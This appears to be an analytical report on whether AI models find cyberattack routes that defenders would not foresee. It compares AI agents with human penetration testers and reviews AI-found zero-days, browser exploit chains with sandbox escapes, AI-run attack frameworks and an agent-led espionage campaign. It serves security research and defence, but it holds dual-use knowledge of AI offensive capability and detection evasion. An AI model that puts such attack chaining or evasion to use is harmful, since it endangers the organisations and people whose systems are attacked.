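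If most of the teams found the model's route, red teams would have anticipated the attack even though the designers did not. If none of them found it or wrote it down, the attack would be unanticipated in the strong sense for teams of that skill with two weeks to work. The human testers would be by far the most expensive part of the experiment, because the range is small and the models' runs are cheap.

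## AI agents and human testers on the same systems

AISI tested Zero Energy without a human red team. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI hackers, only about 12% of the studies compare agents with people. These comparisons are the most direct evidence for the third premise, that AI systems find attacks people would not foresee. When both attack the same system, researchers can list what each found and the other missed. Separate scores don't show this overlap, because two testers who each find ten flaws may have found the same ten or twenty different ones.

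### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents test the security of a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in active use. Everyone started with a student's level of access. Each professional received $2,000 for up to ten hours of work over four days. Seven of them had found flaws in software with thousands of users.

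The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model can hand tasks to any number of sub-agents, and a separate checker tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

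Each valid flaw earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for technical difficulty. If *d* is the difficulty of detecting a flaw and *e* the difficulty of exploiting it, the points for difficulty were

d + e, if the tester exploited the flaw

d − 0.2e, if the tester only confirmed that it was there

| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
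| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its exact rank depends on the scoring, which favours testers who exploit the flaws they find. If confirmed flaws had earned full credit, Professional 4 would have come first and ARTEMIS third.

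The agents made more false reports than the human testers, eight of whom made none. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password and the server sent it back to the login page with a code meaning "OK", which ARTEMIS reported as a successful login.

The second-place finish and the $18 hourly cost in the study's abstract belong to different versions of the agent. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 given for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half of its reports were wrong, so someone would have to check them.

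Other agents did worse with the same models. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, two agents refused the task, and another never got past early scanning. A poor result may therefore reflect the software around a model more than the model.

The models in the university study are also old. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench tasks, just over half of Muse Spark 1.1's success rate in 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models, which would probably do much better.

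### What each side missed

Together, the ten professionals found 49 different valid flaws, and the better version of ARTEMIS found nine. But the professionals spent up to 100 hours in total, and the average professional found only about seven.

The clearest case of an agent finding something that people missed involved an old device for managing a server remotely. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load its login page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS used text commands instead of a browser, so they could still connect, and they logged in with the manufacturer's default password. Six of the professionals had found the same weakness in a newer device. The attack was unanticipated in the weak sense, relative to these ten people, but any of them would have understood it immediately.

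Some of ARTEMIS's other discoveries were probably unique too. Judging by the titles in the published list of findings, no professional reported the open file server that was already hosting malware, or the unprotected controls of a smart-lighting system. These are also familiar kinds of mistake on machines that nobody had checked. ARTEMIS had an advantage because it could follow up several leads at once. One professional noticed a weak directory server, thought it worth investigating later and never went back, whereas ARTEMIS exploited a weakness of this kind as soon as it found one.

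Working through text commands put ARTEMIS at a disadvantage in another case. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a device that displays the machine's screen in a browser. ARTEMIS examined the same kind of device, reported some minor errors in its settings and moved on.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. When they told it only which machine to examine, it still missed at least three of the four. With more detailed hints, it found each of the four at least once. The researchers concluded that the agent was limited by its ability to recognise weaknesses rather than to exploit them. An agent has to recognise a weakness before it can surprise anyone with it, so this result counts against the third premise, at least for the models of 2025.

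The study also contains very few attack chains. On its ten-point scale of difficulty, a flaw that a tester must chain with another scores at least 6. Judging by the published scores, ARTEMIS exploited nothing rated above 4, while three professionals each exploited one flaw rated 6. The better version of ARTEMIS made two invalid reports, both describing something like a chain. In one, it said it had used an exposed file share to get into a database, and in the other, it said it had used the same login details on several systems. Professional 2 also reported reusing login details, and that report was valid.

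A review of 111 studies found a similar weakness in AI agents, which lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). GPT-6.2 Astra evidently had less trouble with this on Zero Energy, so the finding may already be out of date for the strongest models.

### Two searches by the British government

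AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a discovery that does involve a chain of steps. Over two weeks, the institute's staff used several models to look for configuration errors in a separate copy of its own cloud research platform, which had the same defences but no real data. The attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

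One model found a chain of five independent steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's staff had not known about the chain. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. A security researcher who steered a model and approved each of its actions also found the underlying error.

This is better evidence for the third premise than anything in the university study, because the people who missed the chain had built the platform and knew how it worked. After seeing the chain, AISI's engineers called it "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

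But a routine review is much less thorough than a red team. AISI doesn't describe a team that searched the platform for two weeks without AI, so the chain is unanticipated only in the weak sense that the staff didn't anticipate it. The researcher who steered a model can't stand in for such a team, since nobody knows what that person would have found alone.

The platform also had real defences, so the exercise has some bearing on the fourth premise. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Defenders might have caught an intruder who behaved like this, depending on who was reading the alerts and how quickly.

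AISI also had models read the platform's source code, which produced the largest number of reports labelled "high" or "critical". Many of the reported problems were less serious than labelled or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design trade-offs. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered.

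The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) describes a much larger search, in which nine British government organisations spent a month using AI to look for flaws in code they had already published. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The worst would have let an attacker get past a login, expose data or run programs on a government system. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

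The organisations had anticipated some of the findings, which they already knew about and which other controls made harmless. Other findings were new to them, but the case study doesn't report how many. The number of surprises is therefore at most 407, and probably well below that.

The AI's contribution is also hard to measure. One team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had models combine the individual findings into possible attack paths. People chose the targets and checked the results, and the Centre reported that the best findings still depended heavily on human expertise. The models did trace weaknesses from one service into another, which the Centre said traditional scanners can't do. A human team might have done the same in that month, but nobody tested this.

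### Comparisons by companies that sell testing

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, published an early comparison of its own product with human testers. It had testing firms write 104 new web security tasks, then gave five professional testers 40 hours to solve them. XBOW's system solved 85% of the tasks in 28 minutes. The best tester also solved 85%, and the second-best solved 59%. On the hardest tasks, the best tester came first and the system second.

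XBOW's result needs more caution than the university study's because the company chose the tasks and testers, ran the experiment and had a product to sell. Even if the result is accurate, it is weak evidence about what people would not anticipate, because XBOW published the totals but not which tasks each side solved. The five testers together solved 91 tasks (87.5%), leaving 13 that none of them solved. XBOW's system could have solved all 13 or none of them and still have scored 85%.

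The tasks are now too easy to separate the best agents. FireCompass, a competitor, says its agent has solved all 104 tasks, including 100 on the first attempt. Since the tasks are public, newer models may also have been trained on solutions.

XBOW later entered its system in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. It chose them partly because the companies check the reports themselves. In June 2025, by XBOW's account, the system reached first place on the global leaderboard of HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties. The ranking is stronger evidence that the system finds real flaws, but it doesn't compare participants on the same systems, because they choose their own targets. Software can also work on far more targets than a person can.

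Two AI products can also miss different flaws. Aikido, another competitor, paid the consultancy Doyensec to run its product and XBOW's on the same two applications. Doyensec confirmed 49 flaws from Aikido's product and 31 from XBOW's. XBOW's product therefore missed at least 18 flaws that Aikido's found, so a miss by one AI product doesn't show that a flaw is beyond the reach of AI.

In *AI Agents vs Humans* (January 2026), the cloud security company Wiz and its partner Irregular tested AI agents on ten web tasks based on real incidents. Agents using models from 2025 solved nine. The tenth required finding login details left in public code outside the target system. A human tester had solved it, but no agent looked there, which is a small failure of lateral reasoning.

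When the researchers had agents attack the whole domain instead of a single target, the agents found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from one part of the domain to another without following up promising leads.

Wiz also describes a real break-in. An agent spent an hour and about 500 actions looking for the attacker's way in and found nothing. A person then found it in about five minutes by searching for hidden pages with a much longer list of names. The comparison somewhat favored the person, who had watched the agent fail, while the agent had been given a handful of pages to start from and never looked beyond them.

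### RAND's trial

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the largest experiment with people, but it tested whether access to AI models helps people carry out attacks, rather than comparing AI agents against human testers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report this randomised trial, which AISI commissioned, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with less than expert skill attempted security challenges that included three complete attack chains. Only half had access to AI models.

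AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical training. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The models refused to answer some questions from half of their users.

The trial measured how much AI helps less skilled people carry out attacks that somebody else designed. If it had found a benefit, that would have meant more people could attack, which matters to defenders, but it wouldn't have supported the third premise, because the designers already knew the attacks. Not finding a benefit doesn't count against the premise either, because a model can be of little use to a beginner and still find something that surprises an expert.

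RAND soon gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of people, running it with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with AI chatbots had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours.

The trial compared people and AI on the same systems, but the people were not professional testers, so it doesn't show what a red team would have missed. Such results also go out of date quickly. The trial used models of the same generation as those in ARTEMIS, and within months their successors could do alone what people had failed to do with the older models' help.

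### Missed by these testers or beyond any tester

This evidence supports the claim that AI systems find things that particular people have missed. Whether people could have found them depends on how many people looked, for how long, and where they were allowed to look.

The professionals on the university network had ten hours to test 8,000 machines, or 4.5 seconds per machine. If all ten missed a flaw, the most likely explanation is that nobody examined it closely. Suppose a tester has a one-in-ten chance of finding a certain flaw in ten hours, and the same chance in every further ten hours. In a two-week penetration test of 80 working hours, the tester would find it 57% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>), and a team of three would find it 92% of the time.

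The rules of a test can also hide what people can do. The university study forbade phishing and attacks on outside suppliers, both of which real attackers use. An agent under the same rules loses these options too, but the loss may be greater for professionals who are good at deceiving people.

Ten testers are also a small sample. Most of the 49 flaws were each found by only one or two of the professionals, so an eleventh would probably have found several new ones. If one tester in ten would find a given flaw, there is about a 35% chance that all ten miss it. If a quarter of testers would find it, the chance is still about 6%. The section "How capability and novelty are measured" explains how researchers can use the overlap between testers' findings to estimate how many flaws everyone missed.

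It would help to know whether the testers looked at each flaw that only ARTEMIS found and failed to recognise it, or never got that far. Lin and colleagues could check this because they recorded the professionals' screens. Testers did look at the old management device, but a browser warning stopped them. With another hour, a tester might well have tried a different tool.

The same caution applies to what the agents missed. ARTEMIS missed four flaws but found them all once it had hints, and Wiz's agent might have found the hidden page if it had used a longer list.

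None of these studies shows that an AI system found something human testers could not have found. AISI's five-step chain is the best candidate, and a red team could still try to find it on a copy of the old platform. AISI would need 59 testers to try and fail before it could be 95% confident that fewer than one tester in twenty would find the chain. At the $2,000 per tester that Lin and colleagues paid, this would cost $118,000, and the result would apply only to testers given ten hours.

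## Flaws and exploit chains found in real software

Programmers, security researchers and criminals have had decades to search the world's most widely used software, compared with ten hours for the professionals on the university network, and much of its source code is public. When an AI system finds an old flaw in this software, everyone who looked earlier either missed it or kept quiet about it.

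Old flaws are also useful evidence for the strong sense of "unanticipated", which depends on what people would have found without the AI system. A two-week test cannot show this, but if a flaw is 27 years old, people had 27 years to find it without the AI system and did not report it. They may not have looked hard, since even a famous program can contain files that hardly anybody reads for decades. The most informative targets are therefore programs that experts have tested deliberately and often.

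### Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a month of tests at Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines over a network. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers have written whole papers on fuzzing software like FFmpeg, which means testing it with millions of random files, but every fuzzer and everyone who reviewed the code had missed the flaw.

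Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, so it is better evidence of what reviewers overlook than of danger. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but it failed to write a working exploit.

The OpenBSD search that found the 27-year-old flaw took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. People chose the programs to search, and Anthropic says the model then made nearly all of its discoveries "without any human steering".

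Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in programs that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts from a set of Firefox flaws it had found, while Mythos Preview produced 181 from the same set.

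Mythos Preview could also combine flaws. In one case it chained four flaws in a web browser to escape the browser's sandboxes, the barriers that keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build complete attack chains was among the things that worried Anthropic most. Willison quotes Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, as saying that the model combines three, four or sometimes five vulnerabilities into exploits, though each vulnerability achieves little alone.

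In April, outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased findings so that readers could later confirm it had them at the time. It also hired security professionals to check the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports.

Other companies have since tried the models on their own code. Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic, ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its repositories. VPNCentral's *Cloudflare says Anthropic’s Mythos Preview can build working exploit chains* reports that Cloudflare found the model could connect several flaws into a working exploit.

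HackerOne, the bug bounty company, tested the later Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. Aggarwal reports in *Project Glasswing* that the first run found a critical flaw in HackerOne's own code, which the company fixed in under 48 hours. Nobody could have exploited the flaw in the system as HackerOne ran it, but Aggarwal warns that a change on any day could have exposed it. This fits TrustedSec's point that attackers can't use a vulnerability they can't reach.

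### Five attacks in October 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attack chains that an unreleased model built in the laboratory. In Chrome, a visit to one web page let an attacker run programs on the visitor's computer. In Safari, a malicious page could read data from other sites where the user was signed in. Of the other three chains, one copied photos from a locked Android phone that the attacker was holding, one crashed a Windows server, and one took full control of a Linux server without a login.

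Anthropic reported all the flaws, and the companies fixed them before it published. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) examined how much of the account outsiders can verify. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes. The public record of the Windows flaw doesn't list who found it, and there was no public record of the Android fix.

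The Chrome attack used four separate flaws in turn. The Windows and Linux attacks each have a single entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so they may not have combined several vulnerabilities. Exploiting one flaw can still take many steps, but such an attack would give little evidence of whether the model connects weaknesses that people consider separately.

Anthropic says the model needed "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but does not say what people did at each stage. The fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, but the evidence that the model combined them by itself is weaker because it comes only from Anthropic's description. Anthropic also says that a few specialist teams were already doing this kind of work.

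### XBOW's browser chain

XBOW described the human contribution to its own Chrome attack more fully. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran code on a Windows computer as soon as its user loaded a web page. The AI agents used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Google confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a single report.

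One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain with the agents in six days in August 2026, for about $40,000 in AI charges. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that, before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. But the six days followed months of other work. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete Chrome chain took two months.

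The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploits. People decided what to attack, gave the agents background information, questioned their findings and selected the flaws for the chain. XBOW deliberately did not ask one agent to produce the whole attack. The chain is good evidence that AI speeds up the search for individual flaws, but not that it finds combinations people would miss, because people decided what to combine.

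While XBOW was working on the chain, it learned that Google already knew about one of the flaws in it. XBOW had other flaws ready, so it replaced that one and the attack still worked. An attacker who finds flaws quickly can keep several in reserve, so discovering one of them may not stop the attack.

Calif, the firm that found the HTTP/2 Bomb, also built a Chrome exploit chain with AI tools, including Gemini and Claude. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that the chain used five vulnerabilities and took three months of part-time work. It describes one part of the attack, on Linux, as "a novel technique".

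### GPT-6 Astra

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit flaws that people have already found. Cheng and colleagues describe its set of 41 patched flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed version and the fix, and software scores how much control its exploit gains. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%.

A perfect score on ExploitBench shows great skill at exploitation, but the benchmark does not require the model to discover anything. The flaws were also public, so the model might have seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text.

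During this second test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. The testers had given it known flaws to exploit and had not planted these two. The zero-days are more relevant to the claim than the perfect score.

OpenAI also had experts assess Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model built a complete exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control. OpenAI cited previously unknown flaws and working exploits in explaining Astra's "Critical" rating. That matches the threshold's zero-day condition, so the rating doesn't imply that OpenAI had seen a novel strategy.

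Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and below the elite level, predicted difficulty made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's results. The gaps may partly be chance, but they suggest that people are not very good at predicting which systems an AI model can break. This is only a modest surprise, because it concerns where the model succeeds and not how. The exception is the elite level, where people expected the hardest challenges and neither model solved any.

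Astra found several zero-days during these tests. One let an attacker run commands on servers running a widely used database program. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a multi-stage test. It completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. But it was hardly any better at evading detection, scoring 52% on those tasks against Sol's 51%. Defenders may still catch a model before it completes an attack if it finds longer attack paths but is no better at evading detection.

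Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's report of exploit chains in a hardened browser and operating system seems to contradict this, but the two companies used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". Experts also led OpenAI's assessment and may have helped the model choose where to look. Three months later, Astra broke into Zero Energy, which AISI had also hardened, so Irregular's conclusion does not hold for every well-protected system.

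### Which grade of novelty

Most of these results belong to the middle grade of novelty, new flaws of known kinds.

| Result | Grade |
|---|---|
| Astra's perfect ExploitBench score (OpenAI) | None, since the flaws were already public |
| OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws (Carlini and colleagues) | New flaws of known kinds |
| Database, browser and phone flaws (Irregular) | New flaws of known kinds |
| Astra's browser and operating system chains (OpenAI) | New flaws in new combinations |
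| Five attacks of October 2026 (Anthropic) | New flaws, in a new combination in at least the Chrome attack |
| Six-day Chrome chain (Dolan-Gavitt) | New flaws in a new combination that people chose |
| Five-flaw Chrome chain (Calif) | New flaws in a new combination, and possibly a new technique |

The browser chains differ from the museum break-in, where the staff already knew about the gate, the ladder and the window. Nobody outside the research teams knew about most of the flaws in these chains, so nobody else could have foreseen the exact combination. The surprise came mainly from the individual flaws, since the general plan of getting control inside the browser and then escaping its sandbox is so familiar that Google has a standing reward for it.

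The OpenBSD flaw is a better example of an overlooked combination, even though it lies within a single program. It came from two mistakes, the first normally harmless and the second seemingly impossible to trigger. A reviewer who noticed either one could reasonably have moved on. The model found that the first mistake made it possible to trigger the second.

Only Calif's chain might contain a new kind of technique, the largest grade of novelty. The word "novel" could also describe a new variant of an established method, so specialists would have to compare the technique with earlier work. People worked on the chain with several AI tools, so even an entirely new technique would be weak evidence about AI. Calif would have to say who or what first suggested it.

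None of this proves that AI systems can't invent new kinds of technique. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws partly because an automatic checker can confirm them and partly because their team knew how to exploit them. Such a search will naturally find familiar kinds of flaw. A new kind would be harder to recognise, since no checker exists for it and people might dismiss the report as a mistake.

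### Whether anyone had really looked

Sceptics can argue that these flaws may have survived simply because no skilled person spent a day on the right files, since programs such as Chrome and OpenBSD contain far more code than experts can read closely. If so, the AI system found flaws that experts could also have found had they studied those files first.

Fuzzers test a program on enormous numbers of inputs, with no understanding of how it works, and find flaws that experts missed when reading the code. A machine can therefore surprise experts just by trying enough inputs.

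APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) further supports the objection. The article, published by the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes a researcher who used ordinary commercial models to reproduce findings like those of Mythos Preview. The researcher credits this result to the software that organised the models' work. But reproducing the findings was easier than discovering them, because Anthropic had already shown that such flaws existed and where some of them were.

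Human teams are limited partly by effort, because no real team has unlimited time. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester, four people working for six to nine months would cost roughly $230,000 to $350,000. Google pays at most $250,000 for a Chrome chain, so a team would have been lucky to break even. XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI, plus six days of one researcher's time, not counting the earlier work. Many chains that experts could have found were probably not worth looking for until AI made the search cheaper.

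This reply is stronger for Chrome than for OpenBSD. The $20,000 that Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD search would have paid for about 333 hours of a tester's time at the same rate, or eight working weeks. Many companies that depend on secure software could easily afford that. Nobody knows whether a tester would have found the flaw in eight weeks, but the price alone can't explain why it went undetected for 27 years.

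Researchers could give experienced reviewers only the file that contains a flaw, to test whether people had missed it through lack of effort or because they did not recognise it. The reviewers must not have read about the discovery, and some files without known flaws would have to be included so that reviewers could not assume every file had one. If most reviewers found the OpenBSD flaw within a day, people had missed it because they were looking elsewhere. If most read the two mistakes and still judged the code safe, more hours of the same kind of reading would probably not have helped.

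## Attacks in the wild and what defenders need to foresee

Researchers built the exploit chains in Chrome, Windows and Linux so that companies could fix the flaws. Criminals and spies attack organisations whose staff may be watching for them, so their attacks are a better test of the fourth premise, that AI systems can carry out attack chains against defended systems. These attacks also bear on the fifth premise, that defenders are exposed if they fail to foresee the route.

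### A rise in familiar attacks

In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since that month, so the increase was already beginning when Martin wrote.

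The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally made for red teams that lets AI agents run security-testing tools. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's threat research group Talos, warns that such frameworks can chain the stages of an attack automatically, so people with less skill can attack more quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that one framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, writes that some of the attacks the NCSC saw caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

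The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. It said the frameworks' strengths were that they worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failures and cost little. Richard Horne, its chief executive, likewise said that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but that attackers could now find and exploit, on a large scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving those weaknesses in place.

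This is strong evidence that the attacks the NCSC has seen did not involve the two larger grades of novelty, new flaws and new kinds of technique. It is weaker evidence against the smallest grade, new combinations, because attackers can chain old weaknesses in a new way. Familiar kinds of weakness can also surprise defenders. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes. Staff who have forgotten a key have not anticipated the attack that uses it, at least in the weak sense, even though they know that attackers look for keys.

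Google reported a similar change eight days before the NCSC. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving beyond basic prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Arghire (2026) writes in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed groups and criminals use these frameworks to speed up multi-stage intrusions, and that one framework turned flaws into working attacks by itself. This directly supports the fourth premise, since the attacks were real. It has little bearing on the third, because a framework can also turn long-known flaws into working attacks.

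Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) comes closer to the third premise. It found that AI was measurably changing the types of flaw people discover and the pace of discovery and exploitation. But the mix of types can change without any new type appearing, for instance if models find one familiar type more easily than people do.

The models that reached real outside systems during security evaluations in summer 2026 mostly used basic methods, as did the attackers the NCSC observed.

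### Anthropic's 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared attackers' use of Anthropic's models with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers are known to use. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough information to identify the techniques. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, and every observation fitted an existing category.

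The study's method made that result likely. The researchers selected accounts they could map, so an account whose activity fitted no category was less likely to enter the sample. A summary may also describe an unusual attack method in familiar terms. Anthropic could check the selection problem by counting the banned accounts it left out and recording why it could not map them.

The catalogue also lists individual techniques rather than chains of them. There are about 25 trillion ordered sequences of five different techniques from its 482. Nearly all would be useless, but if an attacker had found an effective and entirely new one, the researchers would have recorded only five familiar techniques.

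Guru and colleagues did find that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next and acts without human involvement. The main example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, in which an agent carried out many stages of the attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only 30 techniques, and dozens of accounts with medium scores each used about as many.

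This campaign is better evidence for the fourth premise than most of the attacks the NCSC described, because governments and operators of critical infrastructure usually have some defences. The campaign was new in how much of the work the agent did. Defenders who had prepared for a skilled human team would have recognised the individual techniques, though they might have had less time to respond.

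Few of the other accounts were so ambitious. About 69% used the models to develop tools such as malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used them for lateral movement. Attackers were therefore using AI mainly to prepare for an intrusion, and seldom to move through a network. This may be changing. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

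### Why the attacks are familiar

The simplest explanation is that familiar weaknesses are cheap to exploit and common enough for attackers' purposes. If an attacker can check a company for such a weakness for $1, and one company in 50 has it, a break-in costs $50 on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so even an attacker with that model would spend less by looking for the familiar weakness, as long as more than one company in 168 had it.

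The calculation applies to criminals who don't mind whom they rob, but a spy who wants one ministry's files can't switch to an easier target. If attackers prefer familiar methods because they take less effort, unforeseen routes should appear first in attacks on particular, well-defended targets. They should spread to ordinary crime only as companies fix the familiar weaknesses.

Restrictions on the strongest models may also keep novel attacks rare. Anthropic's sample ends in March 2026, before selected companies began using Claude Mythos Preview, and the attackers in it used models that anyone could buy. The NCSC reported that more recent attackers use cheap open models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. If restrictions are the main reason novel attacks are rare, such attacks should increase within months of attackers getting a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra but without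 its safeguards, whether or not companies have fixed the familiar weaknesses by then.

Attacks that nobody foresaw may also be going undetected. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 attacks take unforeseen routes, and defenders detect 60% of the familiar attacks but only 5% of the unforeseen ones. They would detect 540 familiar attacks and five unforeseen ones. Unforeseen attacks would then make up less than 1% of detected attacks, although they were 10% of all attacks.

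If this explanation is right, there will be more breaches that investigators can't explain. Defenders who search their old records after someone publishes a new attack method will also sometimes find that an intruder had already used it. The explanation applies less well to ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, because the victim learns of the attack however the criminals got in.

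All three explanations could be partly true. For ordinary crime, the evidence favours the explanation that familiar attacks are easier. The NCSC said that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and criminals have little reason to look for new routes while preventable attacks still work. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

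Espionage is harder to judge, because spies choose well-defended targets, can afford the best models and try to stay hidden. The NCSC is better placed than most to notice such attacks because its assessments draw on classified intelligence, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), but it can still count only the attacks that somebody has detected.

### Defences that work whatever the route

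Defenders can block a route they have not foreseen. If the museum's staff had bolted the paintings to the wall, both the intruder with the ladder and a thief with a copied key would have left with nothing.

The cheapest such defence is often to expose less. In the Cloud Security Alliance's formula, a hundred paths that each succeed one time in a thousand give an attacker a 9.5% chance of reaching the target. If a company removes half of the paths, for instance by taking systems off the internet that don't need to be there, the chance falls to 4.9%. If it instead makes every path cross one added barrier that fails one time in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. In either case, the company doesn't need to know which path the attacker would have taken.

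Least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires, is one way to add barriers. In SpecterOps' example, the AI assistant ran on its builder's credentials. If it had only had the access of whoever was using it, an employee with few privileges could not have reached sensitive data through it, even if nobody had thought of the assistant as a route.

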